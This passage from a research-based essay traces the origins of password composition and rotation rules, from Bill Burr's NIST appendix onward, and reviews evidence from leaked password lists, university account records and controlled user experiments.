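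### Burr's interview

A much simpler story is that one man at NIST, Bill Burr, caused these rules to spread. Robert McMillan of the Wall Street Journal interviewed him in August 2017, when Burr was 72 and retired. McMillan's article, *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip*, calls the appendix to SP 800-63 a sort of "Hammurabi Code of passwords" for federal agencies, universities and large companies. "Much of what I did I now regret," Burr told him. He thought the advice had been too complicated for many readers and had been "barking up the wrong tree". He said that people who have to change their passwords make small, easily guessed edits, and that they don't pick good passwords whatever the rules.

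Burr wanted to base his advice on real passwords, but when he asked NIST's computer administrators to let him look at the ones on their network, they refused for privacy reasons. "They were appalled I even asked," he said. He was also under pressure to publish quickly, and he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s. The article doesn't name the paper, though the Green Book and FIPS 112, both from 1985, would fit the description. The white paper can't have been his only source, since the points per character in the appendix come from Shannon's experiment with English text.

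His account of the missing data agrees with the appendix, but the appendix doesn't contain a 90-day rule. McMillan's article is slightly ambiguous, because it says that the appendix advised regular changes and then mentions 90 days without saying where the number came from. Other outlets attributed the number explicitly. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, an article for Fortune published the same day as the interview, listed a change every 90 days among the appendix's recommendations. CTV News and Silicon UK's *Password Expert Regrets Complex Password Advice* also credited Burr with the figure. Gapinski, who went back to the 2004 document, reported that it didn't mention password expiry at all, which is right apart from the two worked examples.

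The dates are an even bigger problem for the popular account. FIPS 112 set a compulsory maximum password lifetime 19 years before SP 800-63. Microsoft was also selling Windows with a complexity requirement and a 42-day default password lifetime before Burr's appendix existed, although McMillan writes that the company once followed "the Burr code". Textbooks were already discussing strong-password policies by then. PCI DSS came out six months after SP 800-63 and could have drawn on it, but its numbers differ from NIST's. The example in SP 800-63 had eight characters and a two-year lifetime, and its entropy bonus was for a rule that required capitals.

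Burr's defenders have mostly argued that his advice was reasonable for its time. Paul Grassi, who led the 2017 rewrite at NIST, thought Burr was being a little hard on himself and said the document had "held up for 10 to 15 years". Sophos News' *Why NIST’s Bill Burr shouldn’t regret his 2003 password advice* (2017) argues that NIST was right to offer something, since many users were choosing passwords like `password123` and would not have chosen better ones without advice. Grassi's remark is generous, given how little anyone had tested the document during those years. The Sophos argument is better, but it supports giving some advice, not specifically advice to mix character types. A blocklist would also have dealt with `password123`, and the appendix already gave credit for using one.

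Bentham's Gaze disagrees, arguing that evidence against the approach already existed in 2003 because Anne Adams and Angela Sasse had shown in 1999 how badly standard password policies suited users. Sasse led research at University College London, which the blog is affiliated with, so it is defending its own side's claim to have found the problem first. The 1999 work weakens the excuse that nobody could have known, but it concerned the burden on users, and Burr lacked data on how the rules changed the passwords themselves.

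Burr and his co-authors can fairly be blamed for crediting composition rules with 6 bits of entropy, which gave an existing practice a number published under a government agency's name. Other people were responsible for the requirement to change passwords every 90 days.

### How the caveats fell away

The documents suggest that it took four steps for tentative advice to become something an organization could fail an audit for ignoring, and that no single document imposed the rules.

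It begins with an estimate or a recommendation that its makers hedge, as Brand and Makey, the Bureau, and Burr and colleagues all did.

A software company has to turn the advice into a setting. The setting for maximum password age accepts only a number of days, so it can't include the condition that the owner can easily adopt a new password. Microsoft set the default to 42 days. An administrator who has no data on leaked passwords has no particular reason to change the default, and can expect awkward questions after a break-in if they made it more lenient.

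Next somebody writes a checklist. A checklist works best when two auditors looking at the same system will give the same answer. Anyone can check in seconds whether the maximum age is 90 days or less, but auditors can disagree about whether a lifetime is the shortest practical one at the least possible cost, so a condition like the Bureau's is a poor checklist item. The Defense Department's control and its guidance show this step most clearly.

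Finally, a contract or regulation attaches consequences to failing the checklist. A shop that takes card payments can't pass its assessment by arguing that the 90-day figure has no known basis, because the assessor's job is to check whether the shop complies. By then, the people who apply the rule have no power to revise it, and the people who made the original estimate may have retired.

The process also tends to make rules stricter. If one standard limits password lifetimes to 90 days and another to one year, changing passwords every 90 days satisfies both. An organization subject to several standards therefore adopts the shortest limit, even if everyone who wrote them would have accepted a longer one.

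The documents show each of the four steps in this sequence, but most of the links between them are inferences. No single rule can be traced through all four steps, because the documents seldom cite a source for their numbers.

### What the documents leave out

Documents are good evidence of what a standard required and when, but not of how much it influenced other organizations. The dates are enough to reject the claim that NIST's appendix started the rules. McMillan's statement that the appendix became the model for agencies, universities and companies may be true, but he cites no count of the organizations that adopted it. The University of North Carolina's list of password conditions also doesn't show whether its three-month limit came from a standard, an auditor, a software default or another university.

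Similar numbers don't prove copying, either. Ninety days is about a quarter of a year, and many organizations run on quarters, so several committees could have chosen it independently. To measure the 2004 appendix's influence, someone would need password policies from many organizations from before and after June 2004, preferably with the minutes of the meetings that changed them.

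## What leaked passwords and account records show

In 2009 hackers broke into the database of RockYou, a company that made applications for Facebook, MySpace and other social networks. One of the hackers posted a file of 32,603,388 user passwords online in readable form, where anyone could download it. Burr, whose appendix had come out five years earlier, had asked NIST's administrators for real passwords and got none.

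Before the RockYou leak, researchers had mostly worked with small collections. *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2010) lists earlier studies of 142 passwords, 300 students and some 25,000 network logins. Researchers who had only hashes could learn nothing about the passwords they failed to crack, which made up 92% of the network logins. The RockYou file showed both strong and weak passwords, and how many people had chosen each. Researchers can use those counts to work out what share of accounts an attacker would capture with any given number of guesses.

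Most RockYou users chose simple passwords. In a random sample of a million passwords, the average length was just under eight characters. About 54% contained a digit, 6% a capital and 3.5% a symbol. Only 0.14% had at least seven characters and all four character types. The most common password was `123456`.

The list included passwords that people had created for several different sites, so no single policy governed all of them. It contained no company logins, and people may take more care over a payroll account than over a social network game. Weir and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that a Twitter administrator had once used `happiness` as his password.

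### Where people put digits, capitals and symbols

NIST's 2004 appendix predicted that people would satisfy composition rules in obvious ways, and the RockYou passwords were largely as it predicted. Among passwords of at least seven characters that contained a digit, Weir and colleagues found the digits in these places:

| Position of the digits | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | `password123` | 64% |
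| The whole password | `1234567` | 21% |
| At the start | `123password` | 6% |
| Anywhere else | `passw0rd` | 9% |

The digits were also predictable. An attacker who just added `1` to the end of each guess could crack 11% of the passwords of this length that mixed digits with other characters.

People capitalized letters predictably, so requiring capitals added little strength. Weir and colleagues took the seven-letter strings from passwords with at least one capital and found that 54% were all capitals and another 36% had only the first letter capitalized. An attacker who tries each word both ways covers 89% of these strings with twice as many guesses, which is equivalent to one extra bit. NIST credited a rule requiring both capitals and non-alphabetic characters with six extra bits.

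People were less predictable with symbols. Among seven-character passwords with a symbol, only 28.5% used the most common arrangement, six letters followed by a symbol. No single symbol dominated as `1` did among the digits. The full stop was the most common at 18%, followed by the underscore at 15% and the exclamation mark at 11%.

### NIST's estimates against a real attack

To test NIST's scoring scheme, Weir and colleagues shuffled the RockYou list and split it into 32 parts of about a million passwords each. They ranked the passwords in five parts by popularity to make a list of guesses, then tried those guesses on a different part. To imitate a minimum length of seven characters, they discarded every shorter password from the part under attack, and did the same for longer minimums.

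NIST's scheme assigns a seven-character password 16 bits of entropy, which allows an attacker 64 guesses at Level 1 and four at the stricter Level 2.

| Minimum length | NIST estimate | Guesses allowed at Level 2 | Accounts cracked | Guesses allowed at Level 1 | Accounts cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 bits | 4 | 0.98% | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 | 18 bits | 16 | 2.19% | 256 | 6.04% |
| 9 | 19.5 bits | 45 | 2.92% | 724 | 7.19% |
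| 10 | 21 bits | 128 | 2.63% | 2,048 | 7.12% |

NIST's standard allowed an attacker to crack at most 0.0061% of passwords at Level 2 and about 0.1% at Level 1. Four guesses cracked about 160 times as many seven-character passwords as Level 2 permitted. Raising the minimum length to eight or nine made the result worse by this measure, because NIST's scheme allowed the attacker more extra guesses than the added characters justified.

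This comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, which relied on a dictionary check to remove the most popular passwords at Level 2. Weir and colleagues also tested passwords of at least seven characters with a blocklist of 50,000, which raises the NIST estimate to 22 bits. At Level 2, an attacker allowed 256 guesses cracked 0.058% of accounts, which is over nine times the limit but far closer to it than without the blocklist. At Level 1, an attacker allowed 4,096 guesses cracked 0.85%.

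Weir and colleagues simulated the blocklist by deleting the banned passwords from the data. The result therefore assumes that people who had chosen those passwords would pick replacements the way everybody else picks passwords. Weir and colleagues acknowledged that many of these people might instead choose the same few replacements.

NIST's estimate also underrated many passwords. If a password had 16 bits in the sense NIST assumed, an attacker would crack every account by the 65,536th guess. After 50,000 guesses, the actual attack had cracked a little over a quarter of them. The scheme overstated the strength of popular passwords and understated the strength of the rest, the same pattern as in system B, where half the users had `Password1!`. No change to the points per character would have fixed this. Weir and colleagues worried about both errors, since an administrator who underrates the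 better passwords will impose burdensome rules on people whose passwords are already safe from online guessing.

### Whether passwords that met a rule were stronger

Weir and colleagues also attacked only the passwords that contained a digit, a capital or a symbol, and set the attacking program to include that type of character. These subsets didn't fall faster, which suggests that composition rules had not made every password weaker. Among passwords of seven or more characters, those with a digit held out noticeably better during the first hundred million guesses of an offline attack. Attacks on passwords with capitals started quickly and then stalled. Passwords with symbols resisted best, even in the first thousand guesses.

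This is poor evidence that a rule would have the same effect, because most of these people had presumably chosen the extra characters freely. Those who used a capital were also more likely to use a symbol (7.9% against 3.2%), and their passwords were slightly longer, so they may just have been more careful. Someone who adds a symbol only because the system demands one can type `Password!1`, an example from Weir and colleagues.

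Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), raised a further problem with comparing subsets of a leaked list. The comparison is fair only if the guessing program works equally well against each subset. A program trained on few passwords with symbols will be bad at guessing them, so the researcher may overestimate their strength.

Even technically minded users chose passwords that held up poorly against offline attacks. Weir and colleagues tried to crack password hashes leaked from phpBB, a forum software project whose users were mostly webmasters and programmers. They used two desktop computers and, in several months, cracked 97% of the passwords that the site had stored with a single round of a fast hash. phpBB had no password policy, so the result can't show how many passwords would have survived under one.

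### Seventy million Yahoo users and one university

Bonneau measured how hard passwords are to guess without cracking any. With Yahoo's cooperation, he used a program to monitor logins on some of the company's servers for 48 hours in May 2011. The program combined each password with the same secret key and hashed the result, and the experimenters destroyed the key before the analysis. The same password always produced the same hash, so Bonneau could count how many users shared each password without being able to read any of them. *The science of password guessing* (2012), his short account on Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that his measure of guessing difficulty requires only these counts. The program recorded 69,301,337 users, more than twice as many as the RockYou leak.

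The University of Cambridge, where Bonneau was a doctoral student, announced that ten guesses were enough to crack 1% of the passwords. That was his rule of thumb. In his detailed figures, the share is just under 2%, and one password alone accounted for 1.08% of users. The same calculation gives about 2% for the leaked RockYou list, so that list was not very unusual, at least for large consumer sites.

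Bonneau compared groups of users and found surprisingly little difference in how hard their passwords were to guess. People who had stored a payment card with Yahoo chose fewer of the weakest passwords, but their passwords were no harder to crack in a long offline attack. Yahoo had used two registration forms, one with no password requirement and one with a six-character minimum and a strength indicator. The stricter form made passwords almost no harder to guess online and added about one bit of strength against offline guessing.

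Yahoo users who had changed their passwords at least five times had much stronger ones than users who never had, by about 2 bits against ten online guesses and 5 bits against offline guessing. Bonneau warned against reading this as support for rotation. Yahoo did not force these changes, and people who change a password without being told to are probably more careful to begin with.

The Yahoo data provide little evidence about composition rules, because users chose their passwords under very few restrictions. Bonneau thought a stricter policy might produce passwords that were significantly harder to guess. In *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) studied more than 25,000 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University, which had a strict policy. Through an arrangement with the university's computing division, they measured how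 well the passwords would resist an offline attack and compared the results with personnel records, login records and a survey. People in the computer science school had stronger passwords than people in the business school, although the same rules applied to both.

Mazurek and colleagues also compared the university's passwords with passwords from other sources. Passwords that volunteers created for research studies under similar rules resembled the university's more closely than did leaked passwords that happened to satisfy the rules. This supports the suspicion about Weir and colleagues' subsets that passwords from people who choose to use a symbol are not a good stand-in for passwords from people required to use one. But everyone at Carnegie Mellon was under the policy, so the study had no comparison group and could not measure what the policy had achieved.

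### From one password to the next

The University of North Carolina's records show what people do when a rotation rule forces them to pick another password, which a leaked list usually can't because it has only one password per account. Zhang and colleagues had 4 to 15 successive password hashes for each of 10,374 closed accounts, used between 2004 and 2009 under the three-month rule. They cracked 31,075 passwords, which gave them at least one known password and a later one to attack in 7,752 accounts.

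They then asked how easily an attacker could work out a new password from the old one. They listed 534 small edits of the kind people make, such as replacing a digit or symbol with another, doubling or deleting one, capitalizing a letter, swapping a letter for a look-alike, or moving a block of characters from one end to the other. The program applied up to three edits in a row, for about 153 million possible sequences.

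The order of guesses matters a lot, particularly online. Finding the best order is computationally intractable, so Zhang and colleagues used a shortcut. Using four-fifths of the accounts, their program picked the sequence of edits that most often turned the old password into the new one. It set aside the accounts that sequence cracked, picked the sequence that cracked the most remaining accounts, and so on. Then it tested the resulting order on the other fifth. There were more than 285,000 sequences of up to two edits, and the first 620 cracked 80% of the accounts that the full list could crack.

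| Edits tried | New passwords found | Average time for each one found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 0.0001 seconds |
| Up to two | 37% | 0.02 seconds |
| Up to three | 41% | 2.8 seconds |

These times are for an offline attack run on a single 2009 processor. The 41% figure is the study's best-known result, but the attacker hardly needed the third edit, which took over 170 times as long and found only another 4% of the passwords.

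The most productive edit was changing the first `1` to a `2`, followed by `2` to `3`, `3` to `4` and `4` to `5`. Next came changing `!` to `@`, its neighbor on the keyboard. An invented user who starts with `tar!heel1` could get through a year like this, with every password satisfying the university's composition rule:

| Month | Password | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `tar!heel1` | |
| 3 | `tar!heel2` | `1` becomes `2` |
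| 6 | `tar@heel2` | `!` becomes `@` |
| 9 | `tar@heel22` | The `2` doubles |
| 12 | `Tar@heel22` | The first letter becomes a capital |

An attacker who captured `tar!heel1` and came back nine months later would find the new password, `tar@heel22`, with the three-edit search. By month 12 the password would be four edits from `tar!heel1`, too far for that search, but an attacker who had kept up with the changes would need only one more edit.

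An online attacker can make only a few guesses. Zhang and colleagues reported that an attacker using the 50 best edits, one at a time, could break into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses "in expectation". That means one of these edits turned the old password into the new one in 17% of accounts, and finding it took a little over four guesses on average. Some took more than five, so an attacker with a firm limit of five guesses got into 13% of accounts. Ten guesses, including some that combined edits, got into 18%. Guessing the ten most popular passwords would have opened just under 2% of the Yahoo accounts. The populations differ, but knowing somebody's old password is clearly a big advantage.

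People also tended to keep making the same kind of edit. In accounts where the user had already done so, the three-edit search found 63% of later passwords.

Choosing a stronger password did not reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by NIST's entropy estimate, the search succeeded against 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next fifth, and 40% to 44% of the three strongest fifths. They guessed, but did not test, that people who have put a lot of effort into one good password don't want to do it again three months later. If they were right, composition rules make rotation less effective.

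An administrator might refuse any new password too similar to the old one, as the Defense Department did when it required four characters to differ. Zhang and colleagues advised against using their search for this, because nobody could explain to users which of the millions of possible variations were forbidden.

### How many intruders a change would lock out

Defenders of rotation can use the same figures to support it. If an attacker can work out 41% of the new passwords, the change locks the attacker out of the other 59% of accounts. That is a substantial benefit against undetected intruders, and no blocklist or minimum length provides it.

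The defence is stronger than that, because the 41% figure doesn't apply to most stolen passwords. It applies to an attacker who can test guesses offline against the new password, for example by stealing the password file again or by holding files the user encrypted with it. Someone who phished a password usually has to guess the new one at the login page.

| Attacker's means of guessing after the change | Still gets in | Locked out |
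|---|---|---|
| Offline, up to three edits | 41% | 59% |
| Online, ten guesses | 18% | 82% |
| Online, five guesses | 13% | 87% |

On these numbers, a forced change would shut out more than four-fifths of the intruders who have to use the login page. Zhang and colleagues concluded that abolishing expiration might be appropriate, perhaps in exchange for requiring much stronger passwords. Their data show that rotation works much less well than its advocates assumed, but they don't show that it is useless.

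The percentages depend on several assumptions, however. The most important is that the intruder still needs the password when the user changes it. An intruder who has already copied the mailbox or found another way in loses nothing from the change.

Suppose 100 intruders have captured passwords unnoticed, and 60 of them finish or find another way in before the next password change. The change affects only the other 40. If each of them gets ten guesses at the new password, it locks out 82% of them, or about 33. If 90 have finished or found another way in, it locks out about 8. The 60 and the 90 are invented, since none of these studies measured how long intruders stay. The value of rotation depends far more on how many intruders still need the password than on whether users change one digit or three.

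The calculation also assumes the login page stops the attacker after five or ten guesses, but a patient attacker can stay under many limits by making a few attempts a day.

Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out 2,622 of the 10,374 accounts because they had cracked too few of those accounts' passwords. If none of those users made predictable edits, the success rates across all the accounts fall to about 31% offline and 10% for five online guesses. Other features of the study tended to lower the measured rates. The program often compared passwords that were several changes apart, whereas an intruder guessing the next password would probably see a closer resemblance. The program also tried only a selection of 534 edits, and Zhang and colleagues expected a longer list to do better.

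A second password change helps less than the first because users who made a small edit once tend to do it again. If an offline attacker can still get into 41% of accounts after the first change and 63% of those after the second, about 26% are still open after six months. Without this habit, the second rate would also be 41%, and about 17% would still be open.

All of this evidence comes from one university with one set of rules. The accounts controlled email and payroll, so their passwords were more realistic than those from a games site. But every user had to change passwords every three months, so Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group that could keep theirs. They therefore couldn't tell whether expecting another change had led users to pick weaker passwords from the start.

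### Actual break-ins

These studies measured how many passwords an attacker could guess, and guessing is only one way attackers get in. None of the studies counted break-ins with and without a rule.

*Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (Nisenoff, Golla and Ur, 2023) describes a case at the University of Chicago. On 30 September 2019, the university's security team noticed suspicious activity on more than 100 accounts, locked them and made the owners change their passwords. All of the owners had also used their university passwords at Chegg, a company that sells homework help and rents textbooks.

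Rotation could have protected anyone who had changed their university password since using it at Chegg. These people cannot be counted from a list of victims, because they would not be on it.

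## What controlled experiments on composition rules found

Leaked lists and one university's records can't show what the same people would have chosen under a different rule. Since 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to find out by experiment. They recruit people online, give each person a password policy, and compare how easily a cracking program would guess the passwords created under each policy.

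### How the experiments work

The participants are workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the later experiments, they earn 55 cents for the first session and 70 cents for the second. The researchers ask participants to imagine that somebody has attacked their main email provider, which now has new password rules. Participants try passwords until one satisfies the policy, fill in a survey and enter the password again. Two days later, they receive an email asking them to return and log in.

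Nobody chooses their own policy, so careful people can't gather in the strict groups. That was the weakness of comparing RockYou users who had added symbols with those who hadn't. (The early experiments gave out the policies in turn as people arrived, according to Ur, Kelley and Komanduri (2012), rather than strictly at random. It should make little difference.)

Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues (2012) had the passwords in readable form, so in *Guess again (and again and again)* they calculated each password's guess number instead of cracking it. The calculation imitates a cracking method, developed by Weir and others, that learns from known passwords and guesses in order of probability. For `Password1!`, the calculation uses how common the pattern is (one capital, seven lower-case letters, a digit, a symbol) and how common each piece is among pieces of its kind. Suppose, with invented figures,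 that 1 in 100 passwords has this pattern, and that the pieces `P`, `assword`, `1` and `!` have probabilities of 1/10, 1/50, 1/4 and 1/3. The whole password has a probability of 1 in 600,000. At most 600,000 guesses can be at least that likely, so the guess number is 600,000 or less, within reach of a patient online attacker.

Kelley and colleagues' program counts the guesses that would come before a password without making any of them. It stops at 50 trillion.

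### Complex passwords against long ones

*Of Passwords and People* (Komanduri, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) tested four password policies on more than 5,000 participants. It measured strength by entropy, so its results on effort are more useful. According to Ur and colleagues' summary, people who had to choose a 16-character password needed fewer attempts to create one than people under a complex eight-character policy, and they reused an existing password less often.

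Kelley and colleagues added more policies and switched to guess numbers. The two studies share much of their data, so they aren't independent evidence. Kelley's team analyzed 12,000 passwords that participants created between August 2010 and January 2011 under seven policies. One policy required only eight characters, and another only 16. The complex policy required eight characters, all four character types and a dictionary check. The other four also required eight characters. One of them added the same dictionary check, and the other three each added a different blocklist, the largest with five billion entries.

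Which rule protected passwords best depended on how many guesses the attacker made. After a billion guesses, the program had found 1.4% of the complex passwords, 9.5% of the 16-character ones and 40.3% of those with only an eight-character minimum. By the end of the attack, it had found 26.4% of the complex passwords, 14.6% of the 16-character ones and 63% of those with only an eight-character minimum.

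The complex policy also included a dictionary check, but the check doesn't account for the whole gain. Another group had the same check and no composition rule, and the program guessed significantly more of that group's passwords at every stage. So the composition rule made eight-character passwords harder to guess, which refutes the claim that such rules make every password weaker.

NIST's much-criticized scoring scheme predicted password strength better here than it had for the RockYou passwords. It gives 18 bits to the plain eight-character policy, 24 to the dictionary and blocklist policies, and 30 to both the complex and the 16-character policies. Kelley and colleagues found that these three groups ranked in the predicted order after 50 trillion guesses. But the scheme couldn't distinguish policies within a group, and the 16-character passwords were clearly stronger than the complex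 ones.

Kelley and colleagues also measured how much subsets like the ones Weir and colleagues used can overstate the strength of passwords created under a rule. Participants in the other groups had created 206 passwords that happened to meet the complex policy. The program guessed 25.8% of these, compared with 40.9% of the passwords created under the policy.

One result suggested that the advantage of complex passwords might not last, because some of it came from attackers' inexperience with them. The 13 most common patterns covered half of 3,000 plain eight-character passwords, but it took 180 patterns to cover half of 3,000 complex ones, so an attacker needs many more examples to learn how people satisfy a complex policy. When Kelley and colleagues gave their program a larger word list and some of the study's own passwords, it guessed on average almost twice as many passwords under the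 three strongest policies, and only slightly more under the rest.

### Length with a lighter rule

The 16-character policy allowed weak passwords such as `passwordpassword`. In *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* (2014), Shay, Komanduri and colleagues looked for a way to prevent such passwords without restoring all the requirements of the complex policy. They analyzed data from 8,143 people who completed both sessions in 2013 under one of eight policies, and improved the cracking program so that it could split long strings into words.

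Policies that required only a minimum length of 12, 16 or 20 characters all did worse than the complex policy against an attacker limited to a million guesses, as in an online attack. By the end of the attack, after about 1.2 trillion guesses, the passwords with 16- and 20-character minimums were significantly stronger than the complex ones.

Two intermediate policies avoided this trade-off. One required 12 characters of at least three types, and the other required 16 characters with at least two words separated by something other than a letter. Shay and colleagues judged both easier to use overall than the complex policy. Neither was significantly weaker after a million guesses, and both were significantly stronger by the end of the guessing. The first policy is itself a composition rule, and at both lengths where Shay and colleagues could compare the two, requiring three character types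 gave stronger passwords than requiring length alone. Their results support relaxing composition rules in exchange for length, but not abolishing them.

Passwords with 16 characters and three character types were the strongest throughout, but 40.5% of participants found them difficult to create, compared with 32.6% under the complex policy and 14.9% under the plain 12-character policy.

About 17% of those assigned to the complex policy quit before finishing the first session, against 6% for the plain 16-character policy. More than half (53.8%) failed to produce an acceptable password on the first attempt. The main reason was the dictionary check, which rejected the first attempts of 37.7% of participants, while 22.6% had used too few character types. (Some failed on both counts.) The check removed everything except letters and compared what was left with a list of nearly three million entries.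 It would have stopped `Password1!`, but probably not `Pa$$w0rd`, which becomes `Pawrd`. These figures are therefore only partly evidence against composition rules, because much of the frustration came from a kind of blocklist.

Many participants satisfied the complex policy in the way NIST had predicted in 2004. In 28% of the passwords, the only symbol was an exclamation mark at the end, and in 54.8% the only capital was the first letter. The program guessed 34.5% of the passwords with at least one of these patterns and 5.3% of those with neither.

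In a later journal article, *Designing Password Policies for Strength and Usability*, Shay, Komanduri and colleagues (2016) again found policies that were both stronger and easier to use than the common complex ones.

### The benefit disappears

In *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords* (2020), Tan, Bauer and colleagues describe two experiments that nearly 10,000 people started in 2019. They compared composition rules, blocklists and minimum lengths, alone and in combination. They also tested a minimum-strength requirement, in which a small neural network in the user's browser estimates how many guesses an attacker would need to find each proposed password and rejects any below a threshold. To imitate an expert attacker, they ran each password through several cracking methods and kept the lowest number of guesses.

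In these experiments, composition rules made almost no difference. Within a million guesses, the attacker found 6.3% of passwords that only had to be at least eight characters long and 5.4% of those that also had to contain all four character types. After 100 trillion guesses, the figures were 48.2% and 48.4%. Each group had only about 300 people, so the difference at a million guesses was about 20 passwords versus 16. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a difference like the one Kelley and colleagues found at a billion guesses would have been obvious.

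Tan and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Cracking tools had improved, especially against passwords with three or four character types, which fits Kelley and colleagues' finding about examples. People had also begun choosing longer and more varied passwords than the rules required, so composition rules made less difference.

The second reason partly reflects the design of the experiment, because every participant saw a meter that rated the password and suggested improvements. Ur and colleagues had already found that people choose longer passwords when they see a meter, on average 4.5 characters longer with one strict version. The result therefore applies best to sites with this kind of meter, and a composition rule might still have some effect on sites without one.

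A blocklist of 555 million leaked passwords did help. The attacker found none of that group's passwords within a million guesses in the first experiment and 0.7% in the second. Participants found this policy about as easy as a plain eight-character minimum. A much smaller list of 96,480 common passwords made no significant difference when the system looked only for exact matches, because people could add a digit to a banned password. When the system ignored digits and symbols, the smaller list worked about as well as the larger one.

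A blocklist can also be too strict for many users. One version rejected any password containing five consecutive characters from any entry on the smaller list. The resulting passwords were strong, but 26% of participants quit during the first session, and 47% of the rest found creating a password annoying.

Adding a composition rule to the large blocklist made passwords weaker. The attacker found 3.1% of them within a million guesses, compared with 0.7% for the blocklist alone, and 50.6% within 100 trillion guesses, compared with 43%. There was no such effect with the smaller blocklist that ignored digits and symbols. Tan and colleagues suggest that weak passwords with all four character types appear less often in leaks, so the large blocklist misses more of them, but they say this needs further research.

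For accounts that need protection from offline attacks, Tan and colleagues recommend requiring at least 12 characters and an estimated strength of at least ten billion guesses, with no composition rule or blocklist.

### Comparing the policies

The table summarizes the main results. The weaker attacker makes a billion guesses in the 2010–11 data and a million in the 2013 and 2019 data. The stronger attacker makes up to 50 trillion guesses in the 2010–11 data, 1.2 trillion in 2013 and 100 trillion in 2019. The 2013 entries for guessing show only whether each policy differed significantly from the complex one. A dash means there is no comparable figure. In 2019 the meter showed problems as people typed, so there were no failed first attempts to count.

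| Data from | Policy | Guessed by weaker attacker | Guessed by stronger attacker | First attempt failed | Remembered days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 8 characters | 40.3% | 63.0% | – | – |
| 2010–11 | 8 characters, four types, dictionary check | 1.4% | 26.4% | – | – |
| 2010–11 | 8 characters, largest blocklist | 2.9% | 31.0% | – | – |
| 2010–11 | 16 characters | 9.5% | 14.6% | – | – |
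| 2013 | 8 characters, four types, dictionary check | Baseline | Baseline | 53.8% | 75% |
| 2013 | 16 characters | More | Fewer | 49.5% | 79% |
| 2013 | 12 characters, three types | No clear difference | Fewer | 41.1% | 74% |
| 2013 | 16 characters, two words | No clear difference | Fewer | 56.6% | 71% |
| 2019 | 8 characters | 6.3% | 48.2% | – | 78% |
| 2019 | 8 characters, four types | 5.4% | 48.4% | – | 76% |
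| 2019 | 8 characters, 555 million leaked passwords banned | 0% | 41.9% | – | 86% |
| 2019 | 12 characters, minimum strength of ten billion guesses | 0.3% | 19.8% | – | 73% |

The last column covers only people who said they had relied on memory, and its differences mean little. In 2013 they were no larger than chance would produce, and in 2019 people under the large blocklist remembered 86% of their passwords in the first experiment but 75% in the second. But more people stored their passwords under strict policies. In 2013, 56.9% did so under the complex policy, compared with 49.9% under the plain 16-character one.

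Composition rules can make short passwords harder to guess, and in the early experiments the improvement was large. The argument against them is that length requirements and blocklists protect passwords as well or better and burden users less. This argument is strongest for length requirements when the attacker has a stolen password file, and for blocklists when the attacker guesses passwords at the login page. A length requirement alone is a poor replacement at the login page because it allows passwords like `passwordpassword`.

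The evidence for blocklists is more mixed than the 2019 figures suggest. In *Password Creation in the Presence of Blacklists*, Habib, Colnago and colleagues (2017) summarize a 2015 experiment by Shay and others in which a blocklist was easier to use than a required pattern but improved security less. Kelley and colleagues' largest blocklist was also no stronger than the complex policy. An administrator in 2012 who wanted the strongest eight-character passwords had experimental support for a composition rule.

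### How closely study passwords resemble real ones

A participant who picks a weak password for an imaginary email account has nothing to lose. To test whether the email scenario affected people's choices, Kelley and colleagues told one group that the password would be used only to link their survey answers. That group chose weaker passwords, so people did respond to the importance of an imaginary account.

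Fahl, Harbach, Acar and Smith (2013) recruited participants from their own German university and judged by hand how closely each person's study password resembled their actual university password, according to Shay and colleagues. In the online study, 46% of the passwords were fully representative and 23% partly so, which left nearly a third that were a poor guide to what the person really used. In a laboratory version, 49% were fully representative and 32% partly so. Mazurek and colleagues' comparison at Carnegie Mellon was somewhat more reassuring, although the study passwords were slightly weaker than the university's.

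These problems affect the percentages more than the comparisons between policies. If everyone takes a little less care than they would with a real account, the ranking may well stay the same, as Kelley and colleagues argue. Dropouts are a more serious problem, because Shay and colleagues based most of their analysis on people who finished both sessions, and the complex policy had lost more of its participants by then. If the people who quit were the ones who struggled most, the results make the policy look easier than it was.

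None of these experiments tested rotation, because each participant created one password and needed it for only a few days. A comparable test would have to make some people change their passwords every three months, let others keep theirs, and follow both groups for at least a year.

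## What users reported and what the rules cost

Researchers have studied how people live with rotation rules mostly by asking them. Users can report things that a list of leaked passwords doesn't include, such as where they keep a password and how long it took them to think of one.

### Writing passwords down and linking them

In 1999, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published an early warning based on 139 answers to an online questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote passwords down in some form, and half used a common element to link their passwords, as in `name1`, `name2` and `name3`.

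Interviewees blamed the rules. One said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Another said that constant changes led to simple passwords that a cracking program could break in seconds. Adams and Sasse concluded that frequent changes made an organization less secure overall. Their interviews are good evidence that some people reacted this way and why, but not of how common the reaction was. Adams and Sasse also didn't measure whether the passwords had become easier to guess.

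*The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* (Inglesant and Sasse, 2010) examined whether much had changed. Inglesant and Sasse had 32 staff at a university and a financial company keep a diary of their password use for about a working week, then interviewed them about each password. Both organizations had composition and rotation rules, but they treated small edits to old passwords differently.

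| | University | Financial company |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 or 8 characters | At least 6 characters |
| Character types | Three of four | Three of four |
| Longest lifetime | 4 months | 90 days |
| New password | Not similar to the last 12 | Not identical to the last 9 |
| Participants who wrote down their main password | 9 of 15 | 0 of 17 |

The university nearly met the National Bureau of Standards' 1985 condition that a new password should be independent of the old one, so an intruder with an old password couldn't get back in by changing a digit. But staff had to invent and learn a new password every four months, and most of them wrote it down. Staff at the company could change `tar!heel1` to `tar!heel2`, which left them nothing to write down but gave them much less protection.

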